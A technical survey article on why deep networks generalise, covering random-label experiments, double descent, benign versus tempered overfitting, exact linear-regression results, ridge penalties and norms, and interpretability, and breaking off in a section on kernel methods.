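# Is deep learning harder to interpret than other kinds of model? Overparameterisation, double descent and benign overfitting outside neural networks

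## Three puzzles about deep learning and two meanings of "uninterpretable"

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A machine-learning program takes a set of examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show, and produces a model, which is a function that then labels new photographs. Neural networks have dominated image recognition since about 2012 and language processing since soon after, and people routinely call them mysterious in two senses. Statisticians have had trouble explaining why the networks predict as well as they do, and it is very hard to work out what a large trained network computes from the numbers inside it.

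The complaint about prediction comes from three observations, all of which conflict with what statistics courses taught for decades. Networks often have far more adjustable parameters than there are training examples, which makes them overparameterised. They can fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. As a network grows, its error on new data can rise and then fall again, which is called double descent.

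### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. Researchers usually train a model on 50,000 photographs and test it on the other 10,000. Training error is the share of the 50,000 that the model gets wrong. Test error is the share of the 10,000 that it gets wrong, and it estimates the true risk, which is the probability that the model mislabels a new photograph from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between true risk and training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical learning theory is about the conditions under which this gap is small, so that performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new data.

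The textbook answer turns on how flexible the model is. Take twenty noisy points that lie roughly along a gentle curve. A straight line misses the bend. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through all twenty points, but it will usually swing wildly between them. Statisticians put this in a formula. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, fitting the model to each, and averaging the squared error at a new point:

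expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the average fit and the truth, variance is the scatter of the separate fits around their average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A more flexible model class has less bias, but its fits vary more from sample to sample. Test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as flexibility grows, and the best choice is a model near the minimum. Interpolation, an exact fit to the training data, should lie well past that minimum, where test error is high again. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook passage that calls such fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

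Later work hasn't overturned the bias-variance decomposition, which is a mathematical identity, but it has cast doubt on the added assumption that variance must keep rising as the model class grows.

### The model classes

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the weights are its parameters. The features can be complicated functions of the raw input, such as its powers, so a polynomial counts as a linear model. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights typically fit the data exactly. Gradient-based training that starts from zero then reaches the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

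A kernel method compares a new input x with each of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. It predicts α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), where k is a similarity function that the user normally picks in advance and each training example has one coefficient α. This is equivalent to linear regression on a very large, sometimes infinite, set of features. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that uses the same kind of similarity function. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and updates that distribution on the training data, so its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty.

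A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Tree ensembles combine many trees. Random forests average the predictions of trees trained on random variations of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors.

A neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and repeats this layer after layer. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write it as f(x) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ₁(W₁x) ⋯)), where the Ws are the weight matrices and the σs the non-linear functions. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Convolutional networks, including the very deep ResNets, are designed for images, and today's language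 models are transformers. The last layer works like a linear regression on features that the earlier layers have learned from the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks this feature learning is largely what sets networks apart, though he notes that other methods can do it too.

### Networks that fit random labels

The experiment that made the puzzle famous is almost embarrassingly simple. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the CIFAR-10 training photographs, threw away the labels, and gave each photograph a random one. There was now nothing to learn. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing the settings of the training algorithm. These are the accuracies they report, in per cent, with data augmentation and weight decay (two common devices against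 overfitting) switched off:

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives about 10 per cent accuracy. The Inception network memorised 50,000 random labels perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the real labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task.

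The network, its size and the training algorithm are the same in both halves of each row, yet the generalisation gap for Inception goes from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Those factors alone therefore cannot explain good prediction, because they were also present in the network that learned nothing.

Nor do the usual devices against overfitting carry the explanation. With augmentation and weight decay both on, Inception's test accuracy on the true labels was 89.05 per cent, against 85.75 with both off. That is a useful gain and clearly not the main story. (The devices do sometimes bite: the AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.)

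### Why the standard guarantees were no help

Classical theory measures the capacity of a model class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary data. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Rademacher complexity is closer to the experiment. To compute it, we label each training input +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the model in the class that best agrees with those labels, and average label times prediction over the inputs. The complexity is the mean of this score over many rounds of tossing. A class that can match any sequence of tosses scores 1, the maximum.

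A typical guarantee is then that true risk is at most the training error plus the complexity plus a small allowance for an unrepresentative sample. A complexity of 1 makes the guarantee uninformative, because no model can be wrong more than 100 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues infer from their random-label runs that the networks' complexity is close to 1. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

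These guarantees cover every model in the class at once, whichever one the training algorithm picks. A class rich enough to fit any labels also contains a network that gets all the training photographs right and nearly everything else wrong. The guarantee has to hold for that network too, so it is too weak to be much use for a network that classifies new photographs well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give an argument that needs no measure of capacity. Suppose noise makes a fraction q of labels unpredictable, so that even the best possible model errs at rate q. A model that interpolates has a training error of zero and a true risk of at least q. Its generalisation gap is therefore at least q however much data it is trained on, so no theorem can prove that the gap shrinks to zero.

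None of this refutes the classical theorems. They establish that low capacity is enough for a guarantee, but a model without a guarantee may still predict well. People had drawn from them the explanation that models predict well *because* their class is small or because training gives up some fit for simplicity, and that explanation failed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these enormous models were not simple by any known formal measure, and they kept that view in an extended version in 2021. Wilson disagrees, arguing that other long-standing bounds pass the test.

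### Double descent in ResNets and transformers

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had already named double descent when *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) tested for it in the networks that practitioners used. In the paper's best-known experiment, ResNets of increasing width were trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with 15 per cent of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. Test error fell as the networks widened, rose to a peak at about the interpolation threshold (the width at which the network could just fit the training set), and then fell again. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as extra label noise or more examples, moved the peak towards larger networks. This is good evidence that the peak's position depends on the threshold rather than on a particular network size.

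Label noise affects the shape of the curve considerably. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the ResNets showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the experimenters added noise. There was a peak without added noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and for six-layer transformers translating German to English and English to French.

In the translation experiments, transformers of some sizes also translated worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. More training data moves the threshold to larger models, so a network that was well past the threshold can end up right at it. Longer training can also make results worse before they improve. With noisy labels, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose and fell again during one long training run.

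To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They conjecture that more complexity helps when this number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may hurt when the two are close. Their intuition is that when the two are close, effectively only one model fits the training data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. When the complexity is far above the size of the training set, many models fit, and training finds one that fits the noise with little harm to its other predictions. They can justify this for linear models, but they call the mechanism in deep networks an open question. The conjecture is also imprecise, because they don't define "well below" and they chose the cut-off for "roughly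 zero" by rule of thumb.

The polynomial from the textbook example behaves the same way. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog account of the work, raises the degree to 1,000 and fits by gradient descent. The curve still goes through every training point, but now it follows the true function quite closely.

It is less clear how often double descent causes trouble in practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the same research, says the effect appears without early stopping or regularisation. Early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data starts to rise, usually removes the peak, although Nakkiran and colleagues found one case where a peak survived it and another where a peak survived weight decay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve generally does not appear in studies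 of how language models improve with size. It also cautions that a raw parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this concern with results from networks on CIFAR-10. Beyond the threshold, the effective parameters in use on test data, a measure of how much predictions depend on individual training labels, decreased as the raw count increased.

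### Two senses of "benign overfitting"

Some of the disagreements in this field come from people using one phrase for two things.

In the strict sense of benign overfitting, which goes back to Bartlett, Long and colleagues, the same trained model fits the noise in its training data and predicts well on new data. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) lists three conditions: the model fits the training data perfectly, no model in the class could be perfect on new data, and the trained model is close to the best possible. In the usual mathematical version, the trained model's excess error over the best model goes to zero as the amount of training data grows.

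Wilson uses the phrase more loosely, for a model's ability to fit noise with no loss and still generalise well on structured data. The model may be trained on the noise and the structured data in separate runs. The Inception network in the table qualifies, because it fitted random labels in one run and predicted well after training on true labels in another. We can't infer from this how close it would come to the best possible error if it were trained on a mixture of the two.

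Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) tested the strict sense in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and vehicles, flipped a share of the training labels, trained a large ResNet until it fitted them all, and repeated this with more and more data. If the overfitting were benign, the damage from the flipped labels would fade as the data grew. Instead the test error levelled off above the best possible value, and at a higher level when there was more noise. They call this tempered overfitting, between the benign kind and the catastrophic kind, in which a classifier ends up no better than guessing. Networks whose training they stopped early came out as benign, but those networks had not fitted the noise. An experiment can only estimate what happens with unlimited data, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The fully trained networks overfit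 benignly in Wilson's sense but, as far as anyone can measure, not in Bartlett's.

### What "uninterpretable" can mean

Everything so far concerns the theory of generalisation, which asks why a learning method predicts well on new data. Interpretability concerns whether a person can work out what a particular trained model computes and why it gives the outputs it does. The two are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues do so on the first page of the paper that started the debate, where they suggest that knowing what makes networks generalise might help to make them "more interpretable". Philosophers have separate terms for the two. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish opacity about what a model has learned from opacity about how it came to learn it, and they tie the generalisation puzzle more closely to the "how". They also note that some philosophers think one cannot fully understand a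 network without understanding why it generalises, but they leave that claim open.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a finer distinction between three things people might mean when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person could do this for a tree with a dozen leaves but not for a linear model with 100,000 weights. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

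Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Linear models seem decomposable because each weight appears to give the strength of one association, but Lipton warns that this reading of the weights is fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

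Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton writes that for linear models, we know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. There is no such proof for deep learning, and no guarantee in advance that the method will work on a new problem.

The three puzzles bear on algorithmic transparency but not on the other two notions. Zhang's and Nakkiran's experiments consist of training networks and counting their mistakes, which does not require looking inside them. A theorem that accurately predicted the test error of every network would not make the 1.6 million weights of the Inception network any easier to read. Conversely, a person can follow a four-question decision tree by hand without knowing why those questions still work for new patients.

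Overparameterisation does not in itself make a model hard to simulate, because the term compares the number of parameters with the number of examples. A model with twenty weights fitted to ten data points is overparameterised, but a person could check it by hand. No one could step through the arithmetic of a single prediction by a large language model, although, as Wilson remarks, many of these models are not overparameterised. The difficulty comes from absolute size, and models of any class can be large. Overparameterisation does make linear regression less algorithmically transparent, because with more weights than examples the data no longer determine a single solution, and the result depends on the training procedure.

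Zhang and colleagues argue that explaining the success of deep networks requires a new theory of generalisation. Wilson replies that none of the three puzzles is unique to neural networks and that theory several decades old already covers them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts like Wilson's attribute a kind of simplicity to trained models without showing why models that are simple in that sense should predict well. Alicia Curth and colleagues (2023) argue that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second descent disappears and the traditional U-shaped curve returns when one counts effective parameters. Mallinar and colleagues think "benign" is the wrong word for most networks that fit noise exactly. On interpretability, Lipton denies that any class of model is inherently transparent. A bolder claim than his is that any other system as capable as a modern network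 would be no easier to interpret.

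## Linear regression: exact results on double descent and benign overfitting

Linear regression has no layers and no learned features, and statisticians can calculate its whole test-error curve in advance. The curve peaks at the interpolation threshold and then descends a second time. For some kinds of data, linear regression also shows benign overfitting in the strict sense.

### Exact fits above the threshold

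Put the n training inputs into a matrix X, with one row per example and one column for each of p features, and put the labels into a vector y. Suppose the labels follow a linear rule with noise, y = Xw + ε, where w holds the true weights and the entries of ε are independent with variance s². With fewer features than examples there is usually no exact fit, and least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared training error. At p = n, exactly one setting of the weights fits every label. Above that infinitely many do, and the minimum-norm solution is

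ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Xŵ = y, so ŵ fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit has the form ŵ + v, with Xv = 0 and v ≠ 0. Since ŵ is a combination of the rows of X and v is perpendicular to every row, the squared length of ŵ + v is |ŵ|² + |v|², which is larger than |ŵ|². Gradient descent from zero ends at ŵ because each step adds a combination of the rows, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to them.

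Substituting y = Xw + ε splits the fitted weights in two:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

The first part is the projection of the true weights w onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. The fit misses any component of w orthogonal to that space, which causes bias. The second part is the training noise's contribution to the fitted weights, which causes variance.

Now suppose the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The excess risk, meaning the expected squared error on a new input beyond the unavoidable noise, is the squared distance between ŵ and w. Let r² be the squared length of w, which is the sum of the squared true weights and measures the strength of the signal. A random n-dimensional space inside p dimensions captures on average a share n/p of r², so the bias is r²(1 − n/p). The variance is s² times the sum of 1/γ² over the singular values γ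 of X, which measure how much the training inputs vary along different directions.

A single training example shows why the variance becomes so large at p = n. With one feature, the fitted weight is y/x = w + ε/x. If x is near zero, dividing by it greatly amplifies the noise, and for a Gaussian feature the average of 1/x² is infinite. With 100 features, the noise part of the weights has squared length ε²/|x|². This is about ε²/100, because |x|² is the sum of 100 independent squares, which are almost never all close to zero.

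The same thing happens with n examples. When p = n, X is a random square matrix, and there is nearly always some direction along which the training inputs hardly vary. An exact fit has to reproduce the noise along that direction, which takes a very large weight. New inputs vary along it by the usual amount, so the large weight ruins the predictions. When p is far below n, the examples cover every direction well and the variance is about s²p/n. When p is far above n, the rows of X are long and nearly perpendicular, so no singular value is small and the variance is about s²n/p.

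### The curve in numbers

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the exact limit as n and p grow with the ratio g = p/n held fixed:

excess risk = s²g/(1 − g) for g below 1

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

The table gives the values of these formulas for n = 100, r² = 5 and s² = 1. The last column uses their formula for ridge regression, a penalised version of least squares.

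| Features p | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Excess risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.79 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Past the peak, the excess risk falls to a minimum of 3.47 at about 180 features, then climbs back towards 5, the excess risk of a model that always predicts zero. This minimum is still well above the excess risk of 1 at 50 features. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ s²), a model past the threshold is always worse than predicting zero.

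So double descent does not imply benign overfitting. At p = 2n, the excess risk stays at 3.5 if we double the number of both examples and features, whereas benign overfitting requires it to go to zero. Adding more features doesn't help either, because it reduces the variance only by losing more of the signal.

This set-up favours small models in one respect, because each row of the table is a separate problem in which the model's p features carry the entire signal. When a model has ten features, the signal depends only on those ten, so the model has no bias and only ten coefficients to estimate.

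The formulas also explain how extra data can make predictions worse. With p fixed at 100, the excess risk is 3.5 with 50 examples, 9.5 with 90, and 1 with 200. The transformers that translated worse after training on more sentences showed the same pattern. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) therefore treats the curve as depending on the number of examples and the dimension of the data as well as the number of parameters.

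### When the larger model wins

In practice a small model usually leaves out something that matters. Hastie and colleagues represent this with a misspecified model, in which the label depends on more features than the regression includes. Let κ be the share of the signal that the included features carry. The missing share is an error in its own right, and it also acts as extra noise during fitting. Above the threshold the excess risk becomes

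r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/g) + (s² + r²(1 − κ))/(g − 1)

Adding features now raises κ, a benefit that the earlier formula left out. In one of their examples, the missing share falls as (1 + g) to the power −1.5. With n = 100, r² = 5 and s² = 1 as before, the best model below the threshold has about 10 features and an excess risk of 4.93. The best model above it has about 350 features and an excess risk of 4.33. The lowest risk is therefore in the second descent, though neither model is much better than predicting zero.

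The larger model has a clearer advantage in what Hastie and colleagues call a latent space model. The label depends on a few hidden variables (20 in their simulations), and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of some combination of them. As features are added, the measurement noise averages out. The excess risk then keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. This curve is much closer than the equal-variance curve to those seen in neural networks. The two curves differ because, in the latent space model, the true weights line up with the directions along which the inputs vary most.

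The peak can occur without noisy labels. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) sampled a smooth step function, tanh(10x), at 51 evenly spaced points and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100. The largest error passed ten million at degree 50, where an exact fit first becomes possible, and then fell until about degree 58. Hastie's formula assumes random inputs, so it doesn't strictly apply to evenly spaced points, but it suggests that whatever the polynomial cannot represent acts as the noise. The final fit never becomes very close, and Trefethen thinks that for such a simple problem the method cannot compete with more targeted ones.

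### Ridge penalties and the peak

Ridge regression minimises |Xw − y|² + λ|w|², so it trades some accuracy on the training data for smaller weights. Along a direction with singular value γ, ordinary least squares multiplies the noise by 1/γ, while ridge multiplies it by γ/(γ² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). Any fixed λ > 0 therefore removes the infinite peak.

For equal-variance Gaussian features, the best penalty is λ = ps²/r², whatever the number of examples. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with this penalty more data never increases the expected test error, for any finite n and p and any true weights. They also prove that when the model is fitted to a random projection of the input, increasing its size never increases the expected test error if the best penalty is used for each size. In their experiments, tuning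 the penalty also removed the peak for random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

The guarantee can fail for non-Gaussian data with noise that depends on the input. Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example in which more data increases test error even with the best ridge penalty. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they conjecture, but do not prove, that more data never increases test error with the best penalty.

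In a real problem, r² and s² are unknown, but we can choose λ without them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after fitting it to all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for equal-variance features, this gives the same risk in the limit as the best λ.

Tuning can also make the worst model size for unpenalised regression close to the best. In the misspecified example above, the unpenalised error is infinite at 100 features, but the tuned ridge model of that size has an excess risk of about 3.7, which is lower than either of the unpenalised minima.

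The peak thus comes from fitting with too little penalty, and having as many parameters as examples isn't enough to produce it. However, a ridge model with a positive penalty doesn't fit the training labels exactly, so these results are not evidence in favour of interpolation. The latent space model does provide such evidence, because with many more features than examples, its best ridge penalty shrinks to zero even when the labels are noisy, so a positive penalty doesn't improve on the exact fit.

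### Sightings before 2019

Trefethen asks whether anyone put the two halves of the curve together before 2019. Perhaps nobody had for polynomial fitting, but several people had for learning from data. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) collects these cases in a letter responding to Belkin's paper on double descent.

The earliest experiment on their list is from 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. They found the peak by varying the number of examples instead of the number of features, and they also showed that regularisation helps. In 1990 Opper and colleagues, who were physicists, gave the first theory. They plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters and proved that, in certain settings, the minimum-norm solution improves as the ratio moves away from one in either direction.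 In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding random features to the input could improve a classifier at the peak. This is surprising, but the singular values explain it. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis, that look much like Belkin's.

Some of these early results contain no peak. Linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, improved steadily in Duin's experiments, and theory predicts the same for a closely related method. So whether a linear model has a peak depends on the quantity that training minimises.

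Loog and colleagues grant that Belkin's paper went well beyond this work, because it also reported double descent in two-layer networks and random forests. Researchers dispute whether all those curves have the same cause. *A U-turn on Double Descent*, by Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, attributes the second descent in several non-neural methods to a change in what the horizontal axis measures.

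### When fitting the noise is harmless

When all features have equal variance, adding enough of them to dilute the noise also dilutes the signal. Bartlett and colleagues worked out which patterns of unequal variance avoid this.

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from strongest to weakest. The theorem uses two effective ranks, which are unrelated to the signal strength r²:

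r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

Both count the directions that remain after the first k, and both come out lower when the remaining variances are uneven. If m equal directions remain, both are m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k* is larger than a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times s², and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise the part of the excess risk due to noise is of order

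s²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

Up to constant factors, this formula is both an upper and a lower bound, so it can be used to tell when noise is harmless and when it isn't. The rest of the risk comes from distortion of the signal and, apart from an allowance for unlucky samples, is at most a constant times |w|²v₁ times the larger of √(r₀/n) and r₀/n. Benign overfitting therefore requires few strong directions compared with n, many more weak directions than n, and a total variance that is small compared with n.

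Take 10 strong directions of variance 1, a million weak ones of variance 0.00001 each, and n = 1,000 examples. The weak variances add up to 10. Unless the constant b is enormous, k* is 10, and R₁₀ is a million. The noise then contributes an excess risk of order

s²(10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.011s²

The first term is the usual error from estimating ten weights from a thousand examples. The second is the error from fitting every noisy label exactly, and it is a tenth as large.

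Each training example has a million weak coordinates, whose squares add up to about 10. The weak parts of two different examples hardly overlap, as their inner product is typically about 0.01, a thousandth of 10. Minimum-norm fitting can therefore correct the prediction for one training example by adding a multiple of its weak part to the weights, which barely changes the prediction for any other input. A new input's weak part overlaps with that of each of the thousand training examples by about one part in a thousand, with random signs, so the squared effect of the stored noise is about 1,000 × s²/1,000,000, which is the second term in the formula.

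The weak directions also act as a built-in ridge penalty. The minimum-norm solution inverts the matrix XXᵀ, which is the sum of a strong part and a weak part. Because the fingerprints all have squared length near 10 and hardly overlap, the weak part is close to 10 times the identity matrix, which is what ridge regression with λ = 10 would add. On new inputs, the model therefore predicts almost as ridge regression on the ten strong directions alone would. It multiplies the strong weights by about 1,000/1,010, which shrinks them by about one per cent. Each training input matches its own fingerprint, so the model reproduces its label, including the noise.

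The built-in penalty can also be too large. If each weak direction had variance 0.01, the weak variances would total 10,000, and the strong weights would shrink to about an eleventh of their proper size. The condition that r₀ be small compared with n rules this out. Equal-variance features fail the same condition, because r₀ is then p. Hastie and colleagues use the built-in penalty to explain why the best explicit penalty in the latent space model is zero. They credit Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995) with the idea that noisy inputs act like a ridge term.

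Benign overfitting is rare when the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. For variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), it occurs only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. A slightly faster decay leaves too few weak directions of similar size, and a slower one makes the total variance infinite. Many kernel methods work in infinitely many dimensions, where overfitting is often tempered instead of benign.

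The condition is much easier to meet in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n. The variances of the main directions can then fall off exponentially, provided every direction also has a little background variance. The total background variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent components without heavy tails, and that the best linear rule gives the true average label. Its constants are also unspecified. It can be used to identify the kind of data for which interpolation is safe, but not to predict the test error on a particular data set.

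### Other norms and other distributions

Everything so far has used the sum of squared weights to measure a solution's size, because plain gradient descent favours solutions where that sum is small. But developers mostly train large neural networks with other algorithms, such as Adam and Muon, which favour solutions that are small by other measures. The ℓ_p norm adds up the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values and takes the p-th root (this p is not the number of features). The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the ℓ_∞ norm is the largest one. In various settings, Adam selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_∞ norm.

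*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that benign overfitting can occur for every ℓ_p norm with p above 1, including ℓ_∞. Earlier proofs for norms other than ℓ₂ relied on Gaussian inputs. This one assumes only independent coordinates without heavy tails and, as before, a small block of strong features and a large block of weak ones. For ℓ₂, the conditions reduce to those of the example above, where the total variance of the weak features must be far below n, and n must be far below the number of weak features.

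The choice of norm changes how weak the weak features have to be. With a million weak features and n = 1,000, the ℓ₂ condition requires each to have a variance far below 10⁻³, while the ℓ_∞ condition requires a variance far below 10⁻⁹. The ℓ_∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so all the other weights can grow to that size without increasing the norm. This allows weak features to absorb the signal unless their variance is extremely small.

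The ℓ₁ norm favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and statisticians had long known that its exact fits work well on clean data but are sensitive to noise. One group conjectured that with noisy labels the excess risk would never go to zero, but Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2022 for equal-variance Gaussian features and a true rule with few non-zero weights. They showed that the excess risk is about s²/log(d/n), where d is the number of features. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, reach the same rate with a geometric proof that avoids the Gaussian comparison theorem used in the earlier one, though they still assume Gaussian inputs. The overfitting is benign, but the excess risk falls very slowly, and bringing it down to a tenth of the noise variance takes roughly 22,000 features per example.

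The Gaussian assumption is essential. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian features with features that take only two values, plus or minus a constant, and keep the same variances. With suitable noise, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ₁ fit is then at least s² log(n)/9 with probability at least one fifth, so it grows with the amount of data. With Gaussian inputs, the ℓ₁ norm that the weak features need to fit a set of residuals is proportional to the residuals' root mean square, so the strong weights settle near the ordinary least-squares answer. With two-valued inputs, that norm depends only on the largest residual, so a few extreme noise values can move the strong weights far from their true values.

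This is a weak practical warning because the construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, or more than about 42 million for 20 examples. It matters for theory because it proves that the variances of the inputs don't always determine whether overfitting is benign. In a small simulation by the same authors, with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features, the ℓ₁ fit was clearly worse than the ℓ₂ and ℓ_∞ fits, which suggests that ℓ₁ fits can do badly at ordinary sizes too.

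### How far the results carry over to deep networks

Theorems show that linear regression can have a peak in test error at the interpolation threshold, and that it can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Neither phenomenon therefore requires a neural network.

Explaining the behaviour of an actual network is harder, but Hastie and colleagues describe a two-step mathematical link between networks and linear regression. First, when a network is very wide and starts from suitable random weights, training may move each weight so little that the output is nearly linear in the changes. Training then amounts to minimum-norm regression on a fixed set of features, one for each weight. The second step, known as universality, replaces these complicated features with Gaussian ones that have the same variances and correlations. Hastie and colleagues prove that this works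 in one case, where the features come from a single random layer with a certain kind of non-linear function and the risk follows the equal-variance formula exactly. A similar substitution gives the wrong answer in Barzilai and Shamir's ℓ₁ result.

Both steps leave gaps. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover even these very wide networks, because the features lack the independent components it assumes. They conjecture that slowly decaying variances in a large but finite space are relevant to deep learning. Hastie and colleagues note that networks normally learn their features during training, which could considerably change how an exact fit behaves.

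That the curves look alike is only modest evidence that they share a cause. In the equal-variance model, error falls after the peak because variance falls, even though bias grows. In the misspecified model, error also falls because less of the signal is missing, and in the latent space model because measurement noise averages out. A falling curve for a ResNet could have any of these causes, or none of them.

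Interventions are a better test. The linear theory predicts that label noise should raise the peak, that more data should move it towards larger models, and that a well-tuned penalty should flatten it. Experiments on deep networks have found all three effects. This is a good reason to think that at least the peak has a similar origin in linear regression and deep networks. The evidence is much weaker for benign overfitting, since the tempered ResNets of Mallinar and colleagues don't seem to be in the regime that Bartlett's theorem describes.

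The fitted weights of a linear model can be hard to interpret even when overfitting is benign by Bartlett's theorem. If the weak variances in the million-feature example added up to 0.001 instead of 10, overfitting would still be benign, but a typical weak weight would be about as large as the noise in a single label. The million weak weights could then be as large as the ten that matter, and a reader who didn't know the input variances couldn't tell from their size that they reflect almost nothing but noise.

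## Kernel methods: what theory says about fitting noise exactly

Kernel regression amounts to linear regression on an often infinite list of features, and Bartlett's theorem suggests that benign overfitting is rare when the list is infinite. Research on kernels shows how much damage an exact fit does in those cases and what kind of similarity function prevents that damage.

### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

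Write k(x, x′) for the similarity between two inputs. Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between the training inputs, and let k(x) be the list of similarities between a new input x and each training input. When K is invertible, the minimum-norm function that fits every label is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

The product k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ is a list of n weights, one for each training label, so the prediction is

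f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

The weights depend on the inputs and the kernel but not on the labels. If x is the third training input, k(x) is the third column of K, so the third weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The fit is therefore exact whatever the labels are.

If the labels have independent noise of variance s², the noise adds s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) to the expected squared error at x. This is s²/1,000 if a thousand labels each have weight 1/1,000, and s² if one label has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

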